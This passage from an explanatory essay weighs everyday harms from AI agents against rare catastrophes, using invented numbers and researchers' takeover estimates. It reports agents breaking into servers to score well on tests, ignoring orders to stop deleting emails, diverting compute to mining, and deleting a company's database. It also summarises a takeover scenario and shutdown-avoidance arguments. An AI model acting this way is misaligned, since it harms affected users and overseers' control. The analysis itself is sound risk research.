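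Skorburg accepts that the protection from takeover is temporary. The worry about rebuilding could last longer, and it complicates Kasirzadeh's account. More reliable agents should help if agents' failures weaken society, but if the problem is dependence on agents, they could make it worse, because organisations would have less reason to keep an alternative.

Dependence isn't always dangerous. Manufacturers rebuilt their factories around electric motors a century ago and could not go back to steam, but manufacturers today can buy generators, and many companies can repair a motor. Dependence is more dangerous when there is no substitute and nobody remembers how to do the work.

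### When damage outpaces repair

Harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than people repair them. Suppose a country's organisations can fix 100 serious problems a month. They can keep up with 90 new problems a month, but if 110 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 a month and reaches 600 after five years.

This simple version has no tipping point. To get one, the backlog itself must make repair harder, for instance because staff spend their time on temporary fixes. Suppose each unrepaired problem reduces monthly repairs by 0.05:

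repairs per month = 100 − 0.05 × backlog

With 90 new problems a month, the tipping point is a backlog of 200, at which organisations also repair 90 a month. If a shock adds 150 problems, organisations clear them in a little over two years. If it adds 250, the backlog grows to about 290 after one year and more than 1,100 after five, even though new problems still arrive at the same rate.

| New problems per month | Shock beyond which the backlog keeps growing | Months to clear a shock of 30 problems |
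|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 | 2 |
| 90 | 200 | 4 |
| 95 | 100 | 8 |
| 98 | 40 | 29 |
| 99 | 20 | Never |

This illustrates Kasirzadeh's hypothesis on a small scale. The backlog before the shock is zero in every row, so counting unrepaired problems would make all five countries look equally healthy. But a shock that the first country clears in two months would overwhelm the last one. Recovery slows well before the tipping point, so slower recovery could serve as a warning.

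The numbers are invented, and the example treats very different harms as interchangeable, but it helps show which harms contribute most to accumulation. The PocketOS deletion added almost nothing to the stock because the company got its data back. A leaked medical record stays leaked, but it doesn't stop anyone from fixing the next problem. Closing the hospital's telephone desk makes later problems harder to fix, which lowers the 100 in the example.

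*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models this last kind of loss over a longer period. Its main scenario assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity each year, and the paper also tests rates from 3% to 15%. If such losses compound, capacity halves in about 23 years at 3%, 8 years at 8% and 4 years at 15%. Any date for the point of no return therefore depends heavily on the rate of loss, which is unknown.

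### Would societies adapt?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe feedback that makes problems worse but not feedback that corrects them. People in their scenarios mostly watch as society declines. In reality, English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. Countries also respond differently. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's labour protections may help it absorb job losses, which would make a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

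In the numerical example, adaptation can stop the backlog from growing without limit. The country with 90 new problems a month has a backlog of 250. If its organisations can repair one more problem each month than the month before, starting in the second month, the backlog peaks at about 255 in the third month and then falls.

Whether smaller harms add up to a catastrophe also depends on how much time society has to adapt. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, argued that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas, partly because organisations, laws and habits have to change first. Coding agents have spread much faster since then, but banks and hospitals still face more obstacles to adopting AI than software companies do.

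Jedlička's criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries and argues that accumulated damage weakens self-correction. But Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how strong self-correction would be at the start, and the outcome depends on that. Kulveit and colleagues argue instead that people may see the problem and still be unable to stop it, because whoever holds back loses to competitors.

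Resistance also doesn't necessarily repair the harm. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause severe conflict before the technology arrives. The objection therefore makes a smooth, unopposed decline less plausible, but it doesn't make the future look much safer.

### What small failures teach

Small failures can also make a society stronger. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to commands sent by agents, which protected all its customers. Bales concedes that dramatic AI accidents might lead to careful regulation that also reduces other harms. Accidents now could reduce the total number if each one prevents several later ones.

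Aviation has learned from its accidents and mistakes for decades. Investigators publish the causes of crashes, and since 1976 US pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA. This works because someone notices the failure, finds the cause and has the power to make others change.

Many AI harms lack one of these conditions. Silent errors, for example, may never be discovered. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that the effects of repeated conversations with AI develop so gradually that they are hard to recognise or trace to a cause.

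People can also learn the wrong lesson from a failure that does little harm. Several space shuttles returned safely with damaged seals in their booster rockets, and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and destroyed Challenger, killing all seven people on board. A company whose agent has exceeded its permissions 50 times without consequences might also come to see this as an acceptable risk.

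Reliable automation also gives people little practice at handling failures, because failures are rare. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic when ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude. They stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Office workers who never have to work without their AI agent could lose their skills in the same way, unless they hold drills.

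### Can anyone test the idea?

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends on critical thresholds, but she does not say where they are. She leaves that to later research, suggesting risk assessment, historical precedents, expert opinion and continuous monitoring as ways to find them. Kulveit and colleagues also list the thresholds for disempowerment as an open question. Even for military AI alone, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework to clearly define gradual disempowerment.

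A danger still deserves attention when its threshold is unknown. Engineers can see cracks growing in an old bridge without knowing the exact load at which it will fall. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for deciding how much to spend, because a government can't tell whether it needs to act this year or in 30 years, or whether the threshold exists at all.

The idea is also hard to refute, because a supporter can say that society is weakening if disruptions increase and that the weakness is still hidden if they don't. Kulveit and colleagues warn that prosperity could mask a loss of influence. Kasirzadeh proposes testing the hypothesis with simulations and historical data, but a simulation will produce a collapse or a recovery depending on the repair rate its designers choose.

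A fairer way to test the accumulation hypothesis would be to make predictions in advance. If harms are accumulating, people who use AI should become worse at working without it, organisations should have fewer alternatives when it fails, and recovery from similar outages should take longer. If agents spread widely for a decade and none of this happened, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

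### Evidence so far

Some evidence of lost skills comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in workload or in the patients may explain part of the drop. It also covers only one skill over a few months, and doctors could probably recover that skill with practice.

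A useful measure of fallbacks would be the share of organisations that can do a day's essential work with their agents switched off. Opinions are easier to find than measurements; for example, in *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, a specialist in food and water security warned that farmers who rely too much on any one technology become less resilient. Regulators could get better evidence by requiring drills at banks or hospitals and publishing how many passed.

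Outage records could show whether recovery is slowing if researchers compare failures of similar size. Ookla found that large outages have become rarer since about 2022, which is weak evidence against the idea that society is weakening. But Ookla measured how often services fail, not how long they take to recover. Microsoft's outage in November 2026 lasted almost a day, but one outage is not enough to establish a trend.

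Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking people's influence by measuring AI's share of economic output, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and what share of major corporate decisions they make. A lasting fall in labour's share of output from its usual 60% would also support their account, though it could have other causes, such as weaker trade unions.

The most direct measurement of disempowerment so far concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed a large number of real conversations with AI assistants for signs that users were forming false beliefs or handing over personal judgements. Some users treated the AI as an authority, and some appeared to follow its complete scripts for personal decisions word for word. In data from user feedback, conversations with the potential for disempowerment became more common over time, but the researchers could not establish why.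 People who send feedback may also differ from other users, and their conversations provide little evidence about whether governments or companies still need people.

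## Should frequent harms or rare catastrophes weigh more?

Rare catastrophes should weigh more than everyday harms if they are anywhere near as likely as some leading AI researchers believe. Critics call those probabilities guesswork and point out that everyday harms are already happening. Even if both sides agreed which risk was larger, they would still need to know how far spending or laws could reduce each one.

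### An illustrative comparison

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose embedded agents cause 100,000 incidents a year at an average cost of $50,000, for a total of $5 billion. Suppose also that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe costing $20 trillion, about a sixth of the world's annual output, is 1 in 1,000. The expected cost of the catastrophe (its probability multiplied by the loss) is $20 billion a year, four times the cost of the incidents. If the chance is only 1 in 10,000, the expected cost falls to $2 billion, and the incidents are the larger risk. The two costs are equal when the chance is 1 in 4,000.

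Some incidents might also escalate, for example by starting a cascade. If one incident in a billion led to the same $20 trillion loss, 100,000 incidents a year would create a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of catastrophe and add $2 billion to their expected annual cost. If one in ten million did, the annual chance would be 1 in 100 and the added cost would be $200 billion.

| Share of incidents that escalate | Expected yearly cost of incidents | Larger risk if a separate catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance | Larger risk if it has a 1-in-10,000 chance |
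|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 billion | The catastrophe | The incidents |
| One in a billion | $7 billion | The catastrophe | The incidents |
| One in ten million | $205 billion | The incidents | The incidents |

The ranking depends on the chance of a separate catastrophe and on the share of incidents that escalate, and nobody has measured either. Researchers are unlikely to learn these numbers from experience soon. They would have to observe 30 million incidents, or 300 years' worth, without a single escalation to be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten million escalates.

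In the bottom row, nearly all the expected harm from everyday incidents comes from the catastrophes they might cause, so someone who cared only about catastrophes would have a good reason to prevent everyday incidents.

### Why averages can mislead

The $20 billion a year is an average. The catastrophe would cost $20 trillion about once every 1,000 years, on average, and nothing in the other years. An analyst who averaged 50 years of records would have a 95% chance of finding no catastrophe and wrongly estimating its cost at zero. This is the usual difficulty with tail risk, the part of a risk that comes from rare, very large losses.

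Everyday incidents are much easier to plan for. If the 100,000 incidents are independent, the yearly number will rarely differ from the average by more than 1%, so insurers can charge a steady premium and pay the claims. A $20 trillion loss is far more than the insurance industry could pay.

Very large losses also do more harm per dollar than small ones. Economists often assume that each halving of people's income does them the same amount of harm. On that assumption, losing 20% of income in one year is about 11% worse than losing 1% in each of 20 separate years and recovering in between. Losing 90% is about two and a half times as bad as 90 separate losses of 1%. The extra harm per dollar is small for a $20 trillion loss but becomes very large as a society approaches total ruin.

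Uncertainty about the probability also affects the comparison. If an analyst thinks that 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 are equally plausible, the expected cost is the average of $20 billion and $2 billion, or $11 billion. Most of that comes from the higher probability. The average is more than twice the cost of the everyday incidents, even though the analyst sees a 50% chance that the incidents are the larger risk.

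### The case for catastrophes first

A catastrophe could kill so many people that even a small reduction in its probability would be valuable. The mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. His figure assumes a cut of 0.1 percentage points, such as from 10% to 9.9%. A relative cut of 0.1% in a 10% risk would save about 800,000. Neither figure counts future generations, whom some philosophers consider the main reason to prevent extinction.

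A catastrophe may also be irreversible. A government that spends too much on prevention can cut the budget later, but it may be unable to undo the damage if it spends too little. Precautions can do permanent harm too. If a long pause in AI development delayed a medical treatment by two years, some patients would die waiting for it.

Another reason to give catastrophes more weight is that an extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. By contrast, Railway changed its deletion process after the PocketOS incident, and airlines became safer by studying crashes. This reason is weaker for catastrophes that people survive, such as a financial collapse or a war, because survivors could still change their laws and systems.

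Some prominent researchers think an AI catastrophe could be close. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making AI systems do what people intend, opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be unable to stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. If development continued at full speed, he put the chance at "something like a coin flip".

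A week later, Christiano told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, and doubted that any single current method had better than even odds of controlling it. Christiano had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but said he was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano was alarmed partly by the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

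Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. He considered current risks low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). He was concerned about superintelligence emerging from AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves (TMTPost, *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*).

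### How much are the estimates worth?

Critics object to putting a number on "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that the public will take Hubinger's figure for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Wright (2026) makes a similar complaint in *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, citing the range of 10% to 25% given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

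Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, explains that a better forecast would predict something measurable by a deadline, so that people could check the result. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tests forecasters this way, but nobody could check a forecast of human extinction after it came true. Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project in which AI systems estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can check the forecasts of smaller disasters, and the results may show how far to trust the forecasts of larger ones.

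| Forecaster | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |
| Christiano, assuming full speed | AI takeover | Three years | About 50% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| AIRO | AI kills about a billion people | By 2030 | Less than 0.5% |
| AIRO | AI kills about a billion people | By 2050 | Less than 5% |

AIRO's and Hubinger's forecasts conflict, even though they describe different events. AIRO's event is much less extreme, so it should be more likely, but AIRO gives it less than half the probability that Hubinger gives the more extreme event, over a period more than twice as long. Christiano's two figures can both be right because they rest on different assumptions. A steady 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years, but he expects a much higher risk if developers take no precautions.

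In the illustrative example, a 10% yearly chance of a $20 trillion loss would have an expected cost of $2 trillion a year, 400 times the cost of everyday incidents. Hubinger's estimate works out at just over 1% a year, which would still make the catastrophe's expected cost more than 40 times as high. AIRO's upper limit for 2050 is about 0.2% a year, or an expected cost of $40 billion, but the true figure could be far lower, so either kind of harm could have the higher expected cost.

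Someone who accepts Christiano's or Hubinger's estimate has little reason to hesitate, so the dispute is mostly about whether to accept it. Both men know the technology well, but neither has a tested record of predicting such events. Doubting their figures is reasonable, but it doesn't justify treating the chance as zero. A government that spends nothing on prevention is acting as if the chance were tiny, even if it never gives an estimate.

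Harford also warns that an accurate forecast can be useless. Planners at a mainframe computer maker once forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not consider that people might get it from laptops and game consoles. In the same way, a government could not tell from a 10% estimate which precautions to take, even if the estimate were correct.

### The case for everyday harms first

Everyday harms are certain to continue, at least some of them leave records, and their victims can be identified. A rental firm that loses its bookings can complain, sue and describe what happened, and a court can order compensation. The risk of having to pay compensation gives companies a reason to be careful, but it cannot deter anyone from causing human extinction, because nobody would be left to claim it or pay it.

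Identifiable victims can also distort priorities. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave about twice as much money to help one named hungry girl as they gave after reading statistics about millions of hungry people.

Work on frequent harms gets faster feedback, and this advantage is harder to dispute. If a new safeguard halved the 100,000 yearly incidents in the example, weekly incidents would fall from about 1,900 to about 960, and a regulator with good records would notice within weeks. But thousands of years of records might not show that a safeguard had halved a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. Catastrophe researchers have to judge their work by indirect signs, such as how models behave in tests, so a developer could spend years on a safeguard without learning that it does nothing.

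*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, compares the fear of extinction with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so extinction would outweigh every other problem however unlikely it was. This objection works against arguments that rely on infinite harms and minuscule probabilities, but it is much weaker against Christiano and Hubinger, who put the chance near 10%, and against Gowers, whose calculation uses a finite number of lives.

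Richards and colleagues also expect plenty of warning. AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations, so a superintelligent system would have little reason to kill them before all this work was automated. This is a good argument against sudden extinction, but a weaker one against a takeover. In the scenario summarised in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), AI systems seize control of the company that built them, spread through the internet and then overthrow the US government. They would not need to kill power station workers to do this, and might coerce or pay them instead.

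El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, ranks risks by how much evidence there is for them and how easily people can reduce them. He places job losses and biased decisions above superintelligence, which he scores "near-zero" for how much anyone can do about it. But he also gives a low score on this measure to concentration of power, one of his observable risks, so a well-documented harm is not always easy to fix. He wrote in November 2025, before the agent break-ins of 2026, that nobody had observed such misbehaviour.

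### Would AI systems seek power?

Many warnings of AI takeover rely on the idea that power helps with almost any goal. An AI system trying to cure cancer would benefit from more money and computers, and from nobody being able to switch it off. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad does not dispute that power is useful, but argues that this falls far short of showing that AI systems would take over.

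A takeover requires AI systems to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad says that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system with several goals might hold back from seizing power for similar reasons.

Supporters of the argument reply that training can produce the wrong goals. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad answers that such failures mostly involve simple systems, and that language models understand instructions and morality much better. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds.

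That test is weak evidence about what an agent would do. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could list the rules it had broken, so being able to state a rule did not guarantee that the agent would follow it. Thorstad is more convincing when he points out that no known failure of this kind shows anything close to a wish to disempower humanity.

Thorstad also examines theorems about power-seeking, mainly those Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Roughly, the theorems show that an agent will do better under most goals if it keeps its options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it reach any one of 99 other states. If each of the 100 states gets a different value at random, shutdown has only a 1% chance of being the best, so the agent would avoid it under 99% of the possible assignments.

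Developers do not assign goals at random, so the number of bad goals an AI system could have is weak evidence of how likely training is to produce one. Thorstad, for example, values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disapproves of robbing her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but that does not mean he could easily have become one.

He also imagines replacing the single "off" state with a large set of harmless states in which the agent would only count sheep. Counting possible goals in the same way would imply that most agents would choose to enter these states and stay in them. So either the danger has an easy solution, or counting possible goals is a bad way to predict behaviour. Even a proof that agents avoid shutdown would not show that they seek to disempower people.

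Thorstad's critique shows that some leading arguments for takeover are incomplete, but not that takeover is unlikely. He thinks the unusual amount of political concern needs an equally strong argument to support it, but someone who compares expected costs might accept a weaker one. Suppose a critic gives the power-seeking argument a 1-in-50 chance of being right, and thinks that if it is right, the chance of catastrophe is 10% per decade. That leaves a risk of 0.2% per decade, or about 1 in 5,000 a year. In the illustrative example, this risk has an expected cost of $4 billion, only slightly less than that of the everyday incidents.

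Thorstad notes that doubts about existential risk also strengthen the case for work on poverty, global health and climate change. Money that a government takes from preventing an AI takeover could therefore go to these causes instead of to preventing accidents with embedded agents.

### Are "rogue" agents an early warning?

In July 2026, an OpenAI system taking a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and stored the test's answers, according to Newport in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own agents had broken into other companies. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) compares these reports to cockroaches, because people who see one usually have many more. Britain's AI Security Institute said a case involving users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, showed the clearest signs it had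 seen of autonomy and deception in the real world without specific prompting, Fortune (2026) reported.

Some people see the same warning in incidents from ordinary work. In March, David Krueger wrote in Fortune (2026) that three incidents in three weeks formed a pattern. One agent published an attack on an engineer who had rejected its code, another kept deleting a Meta safety director's emails after she told it to stop, and a third diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

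Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, disagree. They argue that the usual picture of rogue AI contradicts itself, because it imagines a system intelligent enough to overpower humanity but unable to see that its instructions have become absurd. They think a truly general intelligence would stop and question its task. They describe language models as "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their instructions have started and cannot step outside it. On this view, the break-in at Hugging Face is evidence of AI's limits rather than of rebellion.

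This is a useful warning against reading human motives into software, but it is less reassuring than it seems. A capable system that can't question its task could be very dangerous if someone gave it the wrong one. Highly intelligent people can also pursue terrible goals, so the contradiction is less clear than Archer and Suhendra suggest. They do accept that AI poses other risks.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, blames OpenAI for the break-in. She says basic engineering practices would have prevented it, and that talk of autonomous machines helps the company avoid responsibility. She may be right about the cause, but that would not disprove the warning. Although a stronger barrier would have stopped these agents, the incident showed what they would do when a barrier was weak.

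How much an incident should change a belief depends on how likely the incident would be if the belief were true, compared with if it were false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that agents are heading towards loss of control. An incident that is 1.5 times as likely if they are right should raise that only to about 14%. An incident that is ten times as likely should raise it to about 53%.

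By this test, the PocketOS deletion should hardly change anyone's mind, because the agent gained nothing and did not hide what it had done. Stronger evidence would include an agent concealing its actions, resisting a shutdown or gathering resources that its task did not require. The cryptocurrency case looks most like this, but to judge it, an outsider would need to know what the agent's instructions and training had rewarded. The Hugging Face break-in falls in between, because the agents went to great lengths but did so to get a good test score.

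OpenAI interrupted its own work over some of these problems. In autumn 2026 it paused training and testing of its most capable models for about a week and a half after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explained that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also shelved a planned model that fell short in alignment tests. Reuters reported in September that the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

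These decisions are better evidence of danger than a company's general statements, because delays cost money. They also show that developers can sometimes catch a problem and stop, which gives them a chance to learn before a catastrophe. They have that chance only while the models can't resist or hide, and Christiano worries that this may soon change.

### Where the next dollar should go

Extra money should go where it prevents the most harm per dollar, which is not always the largest risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that spending $100 million on safer permissions and backups would prevent 10% of everyday incidents, saving $500 million a year. Spending the same amount on research into controlling advanced AI might lower the chance of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 0.99 in 1,000, saving $200 million in expectation. The money should then go to preventing everyday harms, even though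 the expected loss from catastrophe is four times as large.

But the easiest fixes come first. If another $100 million prevented only 3% of the remaining incidents, it would save $135 million, and the research would be the better choice. A sensible budget would probably include both.

The case for public spending also depends on what companies would pay for anyway. Companies will protect their own data without public money, but they tend to spend too little on preventing catastrophes, as they do on preventing cascades. This can justify spending public money on preventing catastrophes even where an extra private dollar would do more good elsewhere.

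A low probability of catastrophe can still justify the first, cheapest steps to prevent it. Richards and colleagues note that governments spend relatively little on asteroid defence because a major strike is unlikely. But governments do fund the tracking of large asteroids, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small one and changed its orbit.

The hardest number to estimate is how much AI safety research lowers the chance of a takeover. El Louadi thinks nobody can design controls for a system that does not exist, which may be true of some controls. But Christiano mainly asks AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security against theft, which he thinks might take six to 12 months. Companies could check their progress by hiring people to try to break in.

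The best action also depends on who takes it. Gowers wrote about extinction after the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman gave up research in his field to work on AI safety. Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more than better mathematical theory. But a mathematician cannot negotiate a treaty alone and may be unusually good at developing the theory.

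## Does attention to one danger take attention from the other?

Warnings about extreme AI risks don't seem to make the public much less worried about everyday harms. They may still use up money, expertise or lawmakers' time, but researchers have barely measured this. At the end of 2026, the main rules and proposals cover the most powerful AI models, some sensitive uses of AI, and the financial system. They cover much less of what happens when agents from different firms act on each other's messages.

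### What critics mean by distraction

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause in AI development. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter ignored harm AI was already doing, such as exploiting workers, stealing data and spreading fake media. They called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", and wanted companies held responsible for what their systems produce.

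In October 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reported Timnit Gebru's view that executives at AI companies market unreliable systems as superintelligent and push for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. Gebru called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules meant to control it. A month later, in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she said the talk of extinction carries a "coded message" that AI will bring utopia if these companies control it and apocalypse if they don't. She connected this with their planned share sales and the defence contracts they want.

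AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, takes a milder position. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously but argue that superintelligence gets too much attention and money. They object mainly to calculations that count a nearly infinite number of future people, which raise the same problem as Pascal's wager.

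The distraction argument needs three premises: attention is limited, extreme risks take a significant share of it, and that share would otherwise go to present harms. Even if all three are true, giving more attention to a real and larger danger is not a distraction. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to compare thousands of pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk from one podcast. It found that the speakers disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about current facts. People who doubt the forecasts will therefore see attention to extreme risks as a distraction, even if others consider it a sensible priority.

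### Is attention limited?

Researchers have used Covid-19 to test whether a new threat reduces concern about an old one. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, studied surveys, news and Twitter posts in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid rose, attention to climate change fell, but people did not become less worried about climate change. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* also found fewer tweets about climate change when there were more Covid cases and deaths.

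These results support the premise that attention to one danger reduces discussion of another, but they give much less support to the idea that it reduces fear of the other. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because warnings about AI don't disrupt daily life as the pandemic did. An article about one AI risk may also mention another, so AI risks may compete for attention less than the pandemic and climate change did.

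Institutions have firmer limits on their attention. A committee can't hold two hearings in the same hour, and an engineer testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon isn't checking whether it deletes files.

### Do warnings change what the public worries about?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. A control group read no headlines, and each of the other groups read five, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ only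 in content.

Participants then rated dangers on several scales. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings. The adjusted P value is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Earlier study | Third study |
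|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (P below 0.01) | +0.25 (P = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the second study, that concern fell by 0.42 points, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. This fits El Louadi's argument that people may come to accept present harms in exchange for avoiding an apocalypse. But the larger third study found no fall. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a fall of 0.42 would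 be surprising.

The experiments tested a few headlines, not months of news coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly without choosing between them. Their ratings are therefore closer to a measure of worry than of attention, and the Covid research suggests that attention is more limited than worry.

The results also provide little evidence about lawmakers or funders. A senator who is equally worried about both dangers still has to decide which bill to debate first, and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the experiments do not show how institutions set agendas or award money.

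### Do extreme risks dominate policy?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, considered companies and politicians as well as the public. They reconstructed the distraction argument as a claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. For each of these four effects, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

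They found the argument largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction. Executives have also dominated policy debates in industries such as tobacco, usually by downplaying the dangers. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic AI risks but signed several on problems such as deepfakes.

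Swoboda and colleagues accept there are some trade-offs. A developer worried about bias might spend money on cleaning up training data, while one worried about losing control of AI might think this useless and spend the money elsewhere.

Their evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests. They rely heavily on a 2023 analysis which found that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady, but it could have grown more slowly than it would have without the attention to extreme risks. Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 articles a year on AI risks, 800 of them about present harms. If the total rises to 3,000, with 1,500 about present harms, coverage of present harms has nearly doubled, but its share has fallen from 80% to 50%. Nobody knows how many articles editors would have published about present harms if extinction had never come up. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, also works for the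 Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks.

However, other evidence on lawmakers points the same way. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared US state committee reports on AI with research papers on how people use computers. It found that 44% of the committee reports discussed misinformation, but none discussed AI pursuing its own goals or conflicting with human goals, a topic that appeared in 48% of the research papers. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) found that African AI policies concentrate on economic development, and that their discussion of safety is overwhelmingly about near-term concerns. Where officials barely mention extreme risks, those risks can hardly be drawing attention away from present harms.

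AlgorithmWatch's best example of influence comes from the US Senate. In 2022 a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. That gave people worried about extreme risks good access, but not control of the agenda. Of the nine AI forums the senators held in 2023, one dealt with doomsday scenarios and others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

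### Would the money go to present harms instead?

Work on extreme risks attracts large sums. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research, and Thorstad cites more than $600 million received by the Future of Life Institute. Together, these sums are roughly 4% of the $25.2 billion that investors put into generative AI in a single year. A fair test would compare them with spending on present harms, including company spending on security and moderation, but there seems to be no reliable total for that spending.

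Much of this money would probably not have gone to present harms from AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute its fortune in digital tokens in 2021. He gave another fortune to Covid relief in India at about the same time, so he might have spent the institute's share on medicine rather than on, say, work against biased hiring software.

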